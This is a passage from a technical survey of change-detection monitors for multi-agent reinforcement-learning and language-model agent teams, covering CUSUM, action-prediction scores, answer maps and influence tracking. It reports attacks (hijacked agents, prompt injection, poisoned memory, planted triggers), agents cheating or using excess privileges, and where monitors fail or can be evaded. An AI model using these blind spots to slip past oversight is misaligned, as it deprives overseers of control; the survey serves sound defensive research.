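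These calculations are rough. Alarms may cluster, because each test shares most of its data with the one before. The wait from an arbitrary episode to the next alarm would then be longer than the average gap, and the short delays would be less likely to be due to chance. The alarm rate may also have varied over training, and the paper doesn't report when the earlier alarms came. With only three runs per condition, one unusual run could change the results. The researchers also trained matching runs without a change, to compare learning curves. Measuring the wait for an alarm after episode 20,000 in those runs would be a better test, but the paper doesn't report those waits.

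### What the variance step does

When the moving average advances by one episode, it gains the newest reward and loses the one from eight episodes earlier. The jump in the average is therefore

Mₑ − Mₑ₋₁ = (Rₑ − Rₑ₋₈)/8,

where R is the reward in one episode. A lasting drop in reward affects this difference for only eight episodes, after which both rewards come from the new period. V therefore mostly measures how erratic the reward is, and a team that settled at a steady but lower reward could soon look normal again.

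The test's short memory has a similar effect. About 40 episodes after a change, nearly all the data it compares comes from after the change. In the colour scenario, the reported average and spread imply that every run took at least 180 episodes to raise an alarm, so those alarms can't have come from comparing old behaviour with new. Unless they were due to chance, the detector was responding to how the pair's reward varied as they relearned the task.

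Smoothing also explains why the version without the variance step raises so many alarms. Successive averages share seven of their eight episodes, so they tend to drift together, and ten consecutive averages can easily all be higher than an earlier ten. The test treats this drift as a change of distribution. Autocorrelation shortened the ARL0 of CUSUM charts in the same way.

The researchers also varied the settings in the colour scenario. The last column of the table applies the chance calculation to their results.

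| Episodes averaged | β | Detection delay | Alarms before the change | Further alarms | Probability of delays this short by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.667 | 262 | 8.3 | 10.3 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.667 | 674 | 21.3 | 24.7 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.667 | 1,100 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 16% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 142 | 44.3 | 43.0 | 7% |
| 8 | 1 | None detected | 0 | 0 | – |

Lowering β gives V a longer memory, which makes successive values more similar and alarms more frequent. With β = 1, V has no memory, and the detector never raised an alarm, much as with raw reward.

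Only the chosen setting is clearly better than chance, and the table comes from the same three runs as the main colour results. The chosen setting's 0.5% is therefore too optimistic, because the best of several settings will often look good by luck. The 0.8% from the reward-change runs is stronger evidence because those runs used different random seeds.

### Predicting what teammates will do

In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) monitor actions instead of reward. They train a team, freeze its policies, and then train neural networks to predict each agent's next action from a teammate's observations. They aim to detect an attacker who takes over one agent or tampers with its observations.

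The predictions give each action a normality score,

log(probability of the action taken / probability of the most likely action).

Suppose a teammate predicts that an agent has a 60% chance of moving left, 30% of moving right and 10% of staying put. Moving left then scores 0, moving right scores −0.69 and staying put scores −1.79. Dividing by the highest probability avoids penalizing ordinary actions when actions are hard to predict. The detector averages each teammate's scores for an agent and raises an alarm when any of these averages falls below a threshold.

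The researchers tested this in two StarCraft II battles, a game of tag in which three agents hunt a fourth, and a foraging game. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked episode as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. When the attacker chose the agent's actions to minimise team reward, the AUC was 1.00 in both battles and 0.98 in the other two games. When the attacker tampered with observations, the AUC was 0.999 in the battles, 0.96 in tag and 0.87 in foraging.

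In the ten-agent battle, which can last 150 steps, the detector caught either attack in fewer than ten steps on average, with a false-positive rate close to zero. When attacks began at a random time in the first half of an episode, detection took about 20 steps or fewer. In tag, where episodes last 25 steps, detection was slower relative to episode length because the agents' first moves are nearly random and few of them look surprising. An attacker who knows how the detector works can usually evade it only by doing less damage, although one attack in foraging did full damage and was detected about 20% of the time.

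The detector averages scores instead of using CUSUM, which would need a different baseline at each step because the normal score depends on the situation. For example, if three possible actions have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the expected score is −0.39, but if all three are equally likely, every action scores 0.

### A score with a constant mean

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem for continuous actions, such as the forces a robot applies to its joints. An action a is now a list of d numbers. The network predicts a multivariate normal distribution for it, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the score becomes

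z = −½ (a − μ)′ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

This is minus half of Hotelling's T-squared, measured from the prediction for that moment instead of from a fixed baseline.

If the prediction is right, T² is the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so T² has mean d and variance 2d, and z = −T²/2 has mean −d/2 and variance d/2. Neither depends on μ or Σ, so the baseline for the score stays the same even when the predicted actions change from step to step.

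In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package together. Each action has four components, so the normal score has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. An action with a T² of 16 scores −8, which is 4.2 standard deviations below the mean. With an allowance of 0.5, it adds 3.7 to the lower CUSUM total. The upper total grows when actions stay closer to the predictions than normal.

The average scores in normal play were close to the predicted values in all four test games. In Multiwalker, the average was −2.01, compared with the predicted −2. The match supports the baseline but provides little information about the false-alarm rate, which also depends on the shape of the distribution and on correlation between successive scores. The researchers acknowledge that the scores aren't independent, so the optimality theorems for CUSUM don't apply.

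Besides Multiwalker, they tested Tag, World Comm (a pursuit game) and Pistonball (in which ten pistons move a ball). The table compares three attacks on a single agent, in which the attacker learns to minimise team reward, picks actions at random, or slightly alters the agent's own choices. Each cell gives the average team reward per episode, followed by the AUC.

| Game | Reward without attack | Trained attack | Random actions | Small alterations |
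|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −107.6; 0.996 | −75.6; 0.995 | −42.7; 0.674 |
| Tag | 101.8 | 64.9; 0.993 | 68.1; 0.843 | 90.4; 0.653 |
| World Comm | 37.6 | 26.7; 0.995 | 30.4; 0.677 | 34.7; 0.884 |
| Pistonball | 228.6 | 83.1; 0.999 | 202.1; 0.997 | 215.1; 0.581 |

The detector identified the trained attack almost perfectly in every game. At a very low false-positive rate, it took fewer than five steps on average to detect the attack, counting only the episodes in which it did so.

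The figures from Kazari and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. In Tag, random actions reduced the team's reward by a third, nearly as much as the trained attack did, but the detector's AUC was only 0.84. In World Comm, random actions did two thirds of the trained attack's damage, and the AUC was 0.68.

CUSUM was often much better than a moving average of the same scores. When the attack was random actions, it raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.995 in Multiwalker and from 0.83 to 0.997 in Pistonball. But changing the allowance from 0.5 to 1 in Multiwalker reduced the AUC for this attack to 0.55. An operator would have to choose the allowance without knowing which attack to expect.

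The correlations between the components of an action also matter, because a random action may have ordinary values in each component but combine them in a way the agent never would. A simpler version that treats the components as independent had an AUC of 0.73 for detecting random actions in Multiwalker and 0.53 in Tag.

### From accuracy to false alarms

Neither study reports an ARL0, but an operator can estimate it from their per-episode false-positive rates. If 1% of normal episodes raise an alarm, a team playing 25-step episodes of Tag has a false alarm about every 2,500 steps. The published rates seem to count only alarms about the agent chosen as the victim. A real monitor would have to track every agent, so a team of ten could have up to ten times as many false alarms.

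The tests in *BARD-MARL* (2026) are further from practical monitoring. The paper looks for compromised controllers in a network of traffic signals, 10% to 30% of which are faulty. The detector receives the percentage of faulty signals and flags that percentage of the network, choosing the most suspicious signals. This measures how well the detector ranks the signals, and the paper leaves the choice of an alarm threshold to future work.

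Work on single agents offers a practical way to set thresholds when scores are correlated. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) runs a CUSUM on normal episodes kept out of training, records its highest value in each episode, and sets the threshold so that only 1% of these peaks exceed it. Because the episodes contain the usual correlations, the threshold allows for them. However, the published procedure applies the reset at zero during monitoring but not during calibration, which would push the real false-positive rate above 1%.

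The detector was tested on sensor noise that kept the same strength but became correlated over time. In Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, detection took 13 to 23 steps on average in episodes of about 200 steps. In Reacher, a robot-arm task, the averages ranged from 12 to 197 steps, and the longest averages mean the detector missed the change in nearly every episode.

Nasvytis and colleagues also tried two multivariate change-point detectors from statistics, and both did poorly. In Reacher, both had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. In most cases, they raised an alarm within the first few steps of an episode. Both methods test mainly for shifts in the mean of normally distributed data, whereas a moving robot's observations change all the time.

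The best detector depends on the type of change. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), another single-agent benchmark, includes a mechanical fault that grows over 200 steps, which favours CUSUM because the early readings look normal. It also includes an abrupt shift in the observations of at least two standard deviations, which detectors based on the same distance as T² identify almost perfectly.

### Reward or predicted actions?

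Reward is easy to monitor and requires no model of how the agents behave. If its distribution during normal operation is known, a test based on reward can even be asymptotically optimal. *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) shows this for a generalised CUSUM of one player's payoffs. But reward is usually noisy, and its distribution shifts as agents learn. Behaviour can also change with little or no effect on reward. The small alterations in Pistonball reduced team reward by only 6%, and a team could reach the same reward in a completely different way.

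Predicted actions provide a score at every step and identify the agent that is behaving unusually. Detection took fewer than five steps for the trained attacks and 251 episodes, or about 6,300 steps, for the reward change. Most of that gap may reflect how quickly the behaviour changed rather than which signal was used. An attacker replaces an agent's behaviour at once, while the speaker and listener had to relearn their task gradually.

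Reward should sometimes respond before actions do. When Saberi Khomami and Vassileva moved the goal, the pair initially kept its old habits, so a monitor of their actions would have had nothing to detect until they began to adapt. Their reward could change immediately. An operator who worries about changes in both the agents and their task therefore has a reason to monitor both actions and reward.

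The main drawback of predicting actions is that it requires a model of normal play. Kazari and colleagues trained their predictors on 5,000 to 20,000 episodes with the team's policies frozen. Agents that were still learning could change enough over that many episodes to make the predictions obsolete. Using a separate predictor for each pair of observing and observed agents also requires up to 90 networks for ten agents, although sharing one network among all the observers of an agent reduces this to ten with little or no loss of accuracy.

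An agent with a frozen policy can still behave differently when other agents change. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which detects hidden triggers planted in agents' policies, therefore intervenes only after unusual behaviour persists. Predictions based on the current situation help, but only if the situation resembles one from training.

The normality score can also miss new coordination. Suppose the first software reviewer learns to predict the second one's verdicts on faulty changes while the two are independent. The first will then predict a 10% chance of approval, whatever its own verdict. If the second reviewer starts copying the first, it still approves 10% of faulty changes. Each approval still scores −2.2 and each rejection 0, so neither an average nor a CUSUM of the scores will reveal the copying. As with T², the opposite change is easier to detect. If the reviewers had been copying each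 other during training and then stopped, the score would drop sharply at their first disagreement.

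## How well do these methods work on language-model agents?

Language-model agents seldom receive a reward at every step and have too many possible actions to list, so the signals that work for reinforcement-learning agents are hard to use with them. Some researchers instead question every agent in a group and compare the answers from different dates. Others score agents during a task. Only some of this research involves agents that interact with each other.

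### A shared map of answers

Bridgeford and Helm call the map in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* the temporal data kernel perspective space, or TDKPS. To build it, they ask every agent the same M questions R times at each date. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of p numbers, with similar lists for answers that have similar meanings. They average these lists over the R repeats of each question, which leaves M × p numbers to summarize each agent at each date.

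The distance D between two summaries is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. A standard technique called multidimensional scaling then gives each summary a point z on a map with only a few dimensions. It chooses the points to make

Σ (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − Dᵢⱼ)²

as small as possible, where i and j range over every combination of agent and date. If three summaries lie 3, 4 and 5 apart, a flat map can show them exactly, as the corners of a right-angled triangle. With many summaries, the map usually loses some detail.

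A single map covers all the dates, because separate maps could be rotated or flipped relative to one another, which could make an agent seem to move when it had not changed.

### Testing whether an agent has moved

An agent rarely gives the same answer twice, so its point moves a little between dates even if the agent hasn't changed. A permutation test estimates how much movement to expect from this variation alone. For each question, it pools the agent's answers from two dates and randomly reassigns them to the dates. It then places the shuffled answers on the map and measures the distance between the two new points. If the agent hasn't changed, it shouldn't matter which date an answer came from, so the real distance should be similar to the distances from repeated shuffles.

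After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with at least the real distance) / (1 + B).

If 19 of 1,000 shuffles match or exceed the real distance, p is 20/1,001, or about 0.02.

In simulations, the test flagged 5% to 10% of unchanged agents when it should have flagged 5%. The excess arises because the test shuffles answers that were also used to build the map. Bridgeford and Helm remove this excess by building the map from half of the answers and testing the other half. The table compares the two versions of the test in a simulated group of 25 agents, some of which changed.

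| Answers per question | Changes detected, ordinary test | Changes detected, split test | False positives, ordinary test | False positives, split test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 68% | 10% | 4% |
| 20 | 91% | 78% | 7% | 5% |
| 50 | 97% | 94% | 7% | 5% |

Detection also depends on the choice of questions. In a simulation with 20 questions, the split test detected 79% of changes that affected every answer. When a change of the same size affected only about one question in 20, the test detected 6%, hardly more than its false-positive rate. Detection returned to 80% when the change in that one question was about 4.5 times as large. A few questions on the subject a change affects can therefore work as well as many general ones, but the operator has to know which subject that is.

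### Testing a whole group

A second test asks whether a group's positions have changed overall. Its statistic, a form of energy distance, is

2 × (average distance between agents at different dates) − (average distance at the first date) − (average distance at the second date).

Suppose half of a large group starts at −1 on an opinion scale and half at +1, and everyone then moves to 0. The group's average stays at 0. The average distance between agents falls from 1 at the first date to 0 at the second, and the average distance across the two dates is 1, so the statistic is 2 × 1 − 1 − 0 = 1. If nobody had moved, it would have been 2 × 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. The test can therefore detect agents converging on one view, which a chart of the average would not show. It can't detect the two halves trading places, because the overall distribution of positions stays the same. The tests on individual agents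 could detect that.

The test swaps each agent's two dates with probability one half and recalculates the statistic to find out how large it gets by chance. It doesn't redraw the map, so it needs far less computation than testing every agent. Its false-positive rate in simulations stayed near 5%, and it detected about 50% of changes with 10 agents and more than 95% with 80.

### Ninety-nine simulated members of Congress

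Bridgeford and Helm tried both tests on 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress. All the agents used the same small language model, Ministral 8B. The researchers simulated 14 dates, two a year from 2018 to 2024. At each date, they posed 100 questions about public health, 100 about general politics and 100 about sweets, and asked each one 25 times. To answer, an agent retrieved the two most relevant tweets its member had posted by that date and replied in the member's voice. The model never changed, so any real shift had to come from the tweets.

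The agents' answers changed on all three subjects, but the timing differed. The researchers ranked the 13 intervals between dates by how far the agents moved, and checked whether the largest movements fell near April 2021, the middle of the first two years of COVID-19. The largest movements did fall near that date for public health (rank correlation 0.51, p = 0.014). The answers about sweets also changed, but the changes weren't concentrated around the pandemic (rank correlation 0.01, p = 0.956).

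General politics fell in between, with a correlation of 0.34 (p = 0.11). With only 13 intervals, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.21 when there is no association, so the gap between politics and public health could easily be chance. The contrast with sweets is better evidence that the method detected something specific to the pandemic.

The agents in this group did not interact. Each simulated politician read only the tweets of the member it simulated, whereas the real politicians replied to each other on Twitter.

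Both tests compare two dates, so online monitoring would mean repeating them, and false alarms would accumulate. On 99 unchanged agents, the individual test would flag five to ten at every comparison. The group test would give a false alarm about once in 20 comparisons, which is every ten years at two comparisons a year but every three weeks at one a day. Like a Shewhart chart, a test of neighbouring dates can also miss a slow drift. Helm and colleagues have since built control charts on the same map.

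Questioning agents separately can also miss behaviour that arises mainly in company, such as the cheating in Vaid's networks.

### CUSUM inside a single agent's episode

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, applied CUSUM to agents as they worked. The study covers 2,823 episodes, each a single attempt at a task. Nearly all the results concern single agents, and in most of the failed episodes Dubey had introduced the fault deliberately, for example by corrupting a tool's output.

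The monitor records 43 numbers at each step, in three channels: 32 summarise the text, four measure how uncertain the model was about its words, and seven describe the action, including its type, its duration and whether it caused an error. An echo-state network trained only on healthy episodes predicts the next step's numbers. Its internal connections are random and fixed, so only its output layer needs fitting. This takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 for a conventional recurrent network.

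The monitor divides each prediction error by its usual size in healthy episodes and squares it. Within each channel c, it takes the largest result and averages this over several networks to get a surprise score, q. It then standardises q against healthy episodes and adds it up:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + z(qₜ) − κ),

where z(qₜ) is the standardised score and κ is the allowance. Each channel has its own total, and the monitor raises an alarm when the largest of the three crosses a threshold. Like Nasvytis and colleagues, Dubey sets the threshold from the highest totals in healthy episodes, usually so that 5% of them exceed it.

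Keeping a separate total for each channel prevents the other errors from diluting a change in a small channel. Suppose that every squared error averages 1 in healthy episodes, and that the average of the four squared uncertainty errors rises to 10. The average of all 43 then rises only to 1.84. If the errors are independent and normal, that is a rise of 3.9 standard deviations, compared with 12.7 for the channel's own average. Keeping separate totals applies the maximum rule for many streams to three streams from one agent.

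Dubey found that keeping the channels separate mattered more than the choice of network. A conventional recurrent network outperformed the echo-state network once it had the same separate totals. Removing the uncertainty channel from four datasets left accuracy unchanged, so an operator whose model provider withholds word probabilities would lose very little.

### Which failures it catches

Detection varied widely by type of failure across nine datasets from agents using real tools.

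| Failure | Share of failures detected |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same actions | 48–100% |
| Cascading tool errors | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five datasets |
| Garbled tool results | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

The monitor detects changes in an agent's behaviour well but often misses cases where the agent has been given bad information. An agent that receives the wrong document may still summarise it in the usual way. Adding nine measurements of content, such as whether a search result resembles the query, raised detection of these content failures from 27% to 58%.

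A language model that judged the episodes missed different problems than the monitor did. It caught every change of goal in one set of episodes but only 18% of the episodes with corrupted content, while the monitor caught all the episodes with corrupted content. The two could therefore complement each other, although the judge needs a model call for every check.

No monitor of this kind detected slow changes of goal, even though CUSUM is designed to detect small, persistent shifts. The network predicts each step from the ones before, so its predictions partly adjust to a lasting shift and its errors show only part of it. The same happens with residuals in other control charts.

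Natural failures were even harder to detect. Of 30 episodes run without deliberate faults, at a setting that made the model's output more random, 11 failed. The monitor caught one of the three failures that involved made-up figures, and it generally ranked failed episodes as less suspicious than healthy ones. Even with a baseline from episodes at the same setting, it raised alarms in 36% of healthy episodes.

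At a less random setting, the monitor caught 54% of failures but raised false alarms in 11 of 63 healthy episodes. Simple checks, such as recomputing a total from the tool results, caught 60% with no false alarms. Dubey wrote these checks after inspecting failures from the same episodes, which gave them an advantage, but they still caught 54% of failures in 120 new episodes.

### What short episodes mean for CUSUM

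An alarm during an episode is useful only if it comes before the episode ends, and CUSUM may not raise one in time. Dubey compared a CUSUM monitor with a memoryless one that scores each step separately, using the distance behind Hotelling's T-squared. Over 1,002 episodes with deliberate faults, the CUSUM monitor's advantage grew with the number of steps left after the failure began.

| Steps after the failure began | Advantage in detection rate |
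|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | +9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | +14 points |
| 9 or more | +40 points |

Calculations for a standard CUSUM show a similar pattern. With an allowance of k = 0.5 and a threshold of h = 5, a shift of δ standard deviations adds about δ − 0.5 to the total per step. A shift must be about 2.2 standard deviations to reach the threshold in three steps, and a three-sigma Shewhart chart would also detect about half of such shifts in that time. Over nine steps, CUSUM would detect a shift of 1.1 more than half the time, whereas the Shewhart chart would detect it less than a quarter of the time.

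Episode length can also make one model look harder to monitor than another. On a long research task, the monitor detected 57% of failures by agents running on the open model Qwen and 38% of those by agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the Gemini episodes typically had only four steps left after the failure began, compared with eight for Qwen. Among failures with similar time left, the monitor detected 56% for Qwen and 53% for Gemini.

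Some failures are simply too brief to accumulate evidence about, and a check that can respond to a single step suits them better.

### A new model needs a new baseline

Dubey also calibrated the monitor on agents running on Qwen and then applied it to agents running on Meta's Llama, with the same tasks and tools. Its AUC on the Llama agents was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and it raised alarms in 75% of healthy episodes. After recalibration on healthy Llama episodes, the AUC was 0.885, so the Llama failures weren't especially hard to detect.

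Those alarms were arguably correct as change detections, because the model had changed. But an operator who had switched models on purpose would have learned nothing from them, and would have had no working failure detector until the new model had produced enough healthy episodes.

Moving from a larger Qwen model to a smaller one also reduced the AUROC to about chance. In that case recalibration raised it only to 0.556, so the smaller model's failures may just have been hard to detect.

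### Good ranking, few detections

Dubey then tried the monitor on 1,111 healthy episodes and 771 failed ones from AFTraj-2K, a dataset other researchers built to study failures in multi-agent systems. The AUROC was 0.745, but the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures with a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of healthy episodes. If the false-alarm rate was close to its target, an alarm was no more likely in a failed episode than in a healthy one.

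Both figures can be true because AUROC measures how often a failed episode scores higher than a healthy one, while an alarm with few false positives catches only the failed episodes that score higher than nearly all healthy ones. If every failed episode scored higher than 74 of 100 healthy ones and lower than the other 26, the AUROC would be 0.74. But a threshold that only five healthy episodes exceeded would be above every failed episode's score, so the monitor would catch none of them.

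Short episodes explain much of the result. In 61% of the failures, the episode ended within three steps of the first error, and the monitor caught none of these. Only 53 failures had nine or more steps left after the first error. The monitor caught 51% of those, or about 27 of the 37 failures it caught overall, while the memoryless detector caught 17%.

Results on ATBench, another outside dataset, confirm that AUROC poorly predicts how many failures a monitor will catch. The AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.779, but the monitor caught 31% of the unsafe episodes. It caught about half of the episodes in which an agent used more privileges than it needed, and 4% of those with inaccurate information.

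Scores that are too weak for an alarm within one episode can still be useful across many. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.745 means that failed episodes score on average 0.93 standard deviations above healthy ones. By Siegmund's approximation, a CUSUM chart of one score per episode, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, would raise an alarm after about 12 episodes if every episode began to fail, and after roughly 100 if a third did. These alarms would come too late to save any particular task, but they could show that a system had become less reliable.

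### Monitoring a whole team's log

In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) monitored teams of language-model agents that pass work to each other, including a trip planner and a team that advises on property. Their detector uses autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. Because the autoencoders are trained on normal runs, they reconstruct unfamiliar patterns badly, so the detector uses the reconstruction error as its anomaly score.

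One autoencoder takes each agent's running time, word count and tool use, in the order the agents worked. Another takes embeddings of what the agents wrote. A third combines the compressed versions from both, so it can detect a mismatch between what the agents wrote and how they worked. The score covers the whole team's log. It isn't a CUSUM, and the test results don't include detection delay in steps.

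The researchers simulated more than 2,000 normal runs of each application and tested the detector on 200 further runs, half of which included failures. The table shows results for the combined detector with agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old.

| Failure | Failures detected | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts | 65% | 12% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% |
| Malicious instructions in the prompt | 84% | 24% |
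| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% |
| Poisoned memory | 61% | 65% |

Across the seven scenarios, three of which involved malicious prompts, the detector caught 77% of failures but also flagged 27% of normal runs, or about one in four. A language model that reviewed the flagged logs cut these false positives by about 60%, which would lower the rate to about one in nine normal runs.

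The web-page attack was easiest to detect because it trapped agents in a long series of useless links, which changed their running time and tool use. Poisoned memory mainly changed the text. The combined detector flagged normal runs slightly more often than poisoned ones, while the text autoencoder alone caught 71% of poisoned runs and flagged 28% of normal ones. Combining signals can therefore make detection worse when an attack changes only one of them.

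Solomon and colleagues report that their method takes 0.057 seconds on average to make a decision, while the fastest language-model judge takes more than eight. Like Dubey, they found that a baseline can go out of date. They had to retrain after replacing a tool, but usually not after rewording a task without changing its meaning. Retraining takes just over an hour on an ordinary processor, so collecting enough normal runs will probably take longer.

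### Tracking influence between agents

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) monitors the dependence between agents directly. After each turn, it estimates how much each agent's activity helps to predict another's behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It makes separate estimates for messages, shared memory, tools and execution, then combines them into one matrix of influence.

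The matrix's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. The method tracks the gap between them,

g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁.

The gap is 1 when one agent influences another without being influenced in return (λ₂ is zero), and 0 when the two influence each other equally (λ₁ and λ₂ are equal). So a shrinking gap can be a sign that agents have begun to reinforce each other.

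The method flags a possible cascade, in which a bad influence spreads and strengthens, when the overall influence and λ₁ both grow while the gap g shrinks. It raises an alarm at once if a chain of strong links runs through the group and either the structure has changed abruptly or the influence has spread over several channels. Otherwise, it waits for 1/g turns, counting the current one, and raises an alarm if the warning signs held in at least half of them. With a gap of 0.25, the wait is four turns, so the alarm comes three turns after the first sign. Requiring the signs to persist filters out brief bursts of ordinary teamwork but makes detection slower.

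The researchers tested 558 attacks and 169 harmless scenarios in each of four frameworks for building teams of agents, with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model. In the AutoGen framework, the method caught 87% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, and 79% within five turns of the attack. The best competing method, which analyses the pattern of communication between agents, caught 65%, and 52% within five turns. A language-model judge that read the last ten turns caught 61%, and a filter that screened individual messages caught 28%.

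The result for LLM Debate, a framework in which agents argue over an answer, is less clear. Venkatesh and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 84%, but their rates for individual attack types are 72% to 76%, and the overall rate can't be higher than the highest of these. In MetaGPT, whose agents have specialised roles, detection ranged from 72% to 78%. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, since 5% of 169 harmless scenarios is only about eight false alarms.

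This is the closest of these tests to online detection of a shift in joint behaviour, but every cascade began with a deliberate attack. In Vaid's networks, agents were supposed to read their neighbours' code and picked up cheating that way, so its spread might have been harder to distinguish from ordinary influence.

### Errors that nobody planted

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on 17,180 actions taken by teams of agents. About a fifth of the actions were wrong, and the agents made these errors on their own. The teams, which used models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, solved puzzles modelled on an escape room. Each action had a known correct result, so a program could label every mistake.

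The best detector that used no training examples had an AUROC of about 0.60, and the best one trained only on normal actions reached 0.70. Control charts also learn only from normal data, so 0.70 is the more relevant figure for them. With labels for every training action, the best detector reached 0.88, but an operator would rarely have so many labels. The tests scored individual actions and didn't measure how soon a sequential method would raise an alarm.

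Errors in planning the order of the puzzles were the hardest to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51. Those errors never stopped a team from solving the puzzle it was working on. Depending on the model, 8% to 30% of all wrong actions occurred in puzzles that the team solved anyway, so a chart of solved puzzles would have missed them.

When one error led to others, detectors tended to catch the first less often than the same kinds of error overall, by up to four percentage points. They generally caught errors in the middle of a chain more often, by as much as 12 points for detectors trained on labels. A monitor that accumulates evidence might detect the problem from those later errors, but the first one would already have spread by then.

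One language-model detector's AUROC also varied by nearly 0.38 depending on which model had produced the actions. Detectors with more labelled examples varied less.

### Finding where a failure began

After an alarm, someone has to find its source. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, adapted a method from factories, where a fault at one workstation can affect every later one. They divide an episode into stages and describe the condition of stage k by a list of numbers, xₖ, with

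xₖ = F xₖ₋₁ + B uₖ + H zₖ + noise.

Here uₖ is the information supplied to the stage and zₖ is a fault that enters there. F determines how much of an earlier disturbance carries over, and B and H determine how the new information and the fault affect the stage. If F is 0.9 for errors in retrieved facts, a retrieval error of size 1 has size 0.9 at the next stage. A fault that enters at the second stage can't explain a deviation at the first. The method estimates F and B from normal episodes, then looks for the fault whose expected after-effects best match the deviations in a failed episode.

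In failed episodes from Magentic-One, a team in which one agent directs several others, the method identified the exact step that caused the failure 39% of the time, compared with 32% for the best of three ways of asking GPT-5.5 and 14% for random guessing. On a set of tool-use tasks with no distinct agents, the method scored 38% and GPT-5.5 scored at best 17%. When the method ignored how faults carry over, its accuracy fell to 36% on the Magentic-One episodes and 28% on the tool-use tasks.

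Zhang and colleagues analyse episodes that have already ended in failure, so their method can't replace an alarm, but it can help narrow down the source of a failure after an alarm. For the Magentic-One team, the method's first three suggestions included the true source 54% of the time. For the same team, monitoring a well-chosen tenth of the stages worked as well as monitoring all of them.

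## Can a monitor tell ordinary learning from a harmful change?

Many detectors work only on agents that have stopped learning. Kazari and colleagues, for example, froze their teams' policies before training the networks that predict each agent's actions. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that the classical theory also assumes a known, fixed distribution, which a group that is still learning does not have.

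When several agents learn at once, each one changes the problem the others are learning to solve. Suppose one agent in a team learns to write shorter handover notes. The agent that receives them starts asking follow-up questions, and the first agent responds by adding a checklist. A chart of messages per task would rise and then fall, although nothing had gone wrong. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* calls this the moving target problem, and because of it, most results about single learners no longer hold.

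Language-model agents can learn like this even though their weights stay frozen. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) tests agents that improve by storing memories, rewriting part of their instructions, or editing their skill files and controller code. It starts from the premise that nobody knows whether such changes build up lasting gains or interfere with each other. An operator therefore can't assume that a learned change is harmless.

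### Five agents that share what they learn

Helm and colleagues simulated a group that has to keep changing to stay accurate. Five agents running on GPT-4o mini answer 50 questions. Forty have permanent answers, while the other ten, like questions about the weather, have answers that change with a probability of 4% per step. Each agent starts with the answers to eight permanent questions and two changing ones, and can learn the rest only from the others. At every step, each agent picks another at random and asks it five questions, favouring questions it hasn't asked recently.

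In one version, agents kept the first answer they learned to each question. Their accuracy on the changing questions soon fell to about 20%, which matches the two in ten that each agent tracked itself. In the other version, agents stored new answers and gave recent memories more weight, and their accuracy on these questions stayed much higher. Both groups answered the permanent questions almost perfectly.

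The researchers placed every agent at every step on Bridgeford and Helm's map of answers. They reduced the map to one number per step, which they call the iso-mirror. The method measures how much the group's positions on the map differ between each pair of steps, and arranges the steps along a line so that similar ones lie close together. If steps 1 and 2 differ by 1, steps 2 and 3 by 1, and steps 1 and 3 by 2, the steps get the numbers 0, 1 and 2. For the group that kept its first answers, the number soon settled at a constant value. That group would have been the easiest to monitor, but many of its answers were out of date.

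Helm and colleagues plotted the learning group's iso-mirror on Shewhart charts with limits at three standard deviations. The first chart used a fixed baseline from steps 100 to 300, but the iso-mirror value drifted below it and the chart repeatedly raised alarms during ordinary learning. The second used an adaptive baseline, re-estimated at each step from the previous 200 steps, and the value stayed mostly within the limits. In another run, one of the five agents abruptly began giving meaningless answers. The adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row, while the other agents' accuracy fell sharply and then partly recovered.

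The paper reports no ARL0 or average detection delay for these charts. It does derive the false-alarm rate of an adaptive chart when readings are normal and independent, which is

P(|T| > k√(w/(w + 1))).

Here w is the number of readings in the window, k is the width of the limits in standard deviations, and T follows Student's t distribution with w − 1 degrees of freedom. A 200-step window with three-sigma limits gives a false alarm about every 320 steps, compared with every 370 steps when the baseline is known exactly. A 20-step window gives one about every 115 steps, because 20 readings estimate the limits poorly.

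### Why an adaptive baseline absorbs a lasting shift

Suppose the mean jumps by δ standard deviations and stays there. After n steps, the window holds n readings from after the jump and w − n from before it. The window's average has moved by nδ/w, while new readings have moved by δ. The chart responds only to the gap between them:

δ − (n/w)δ = (1 − n/w)δ.

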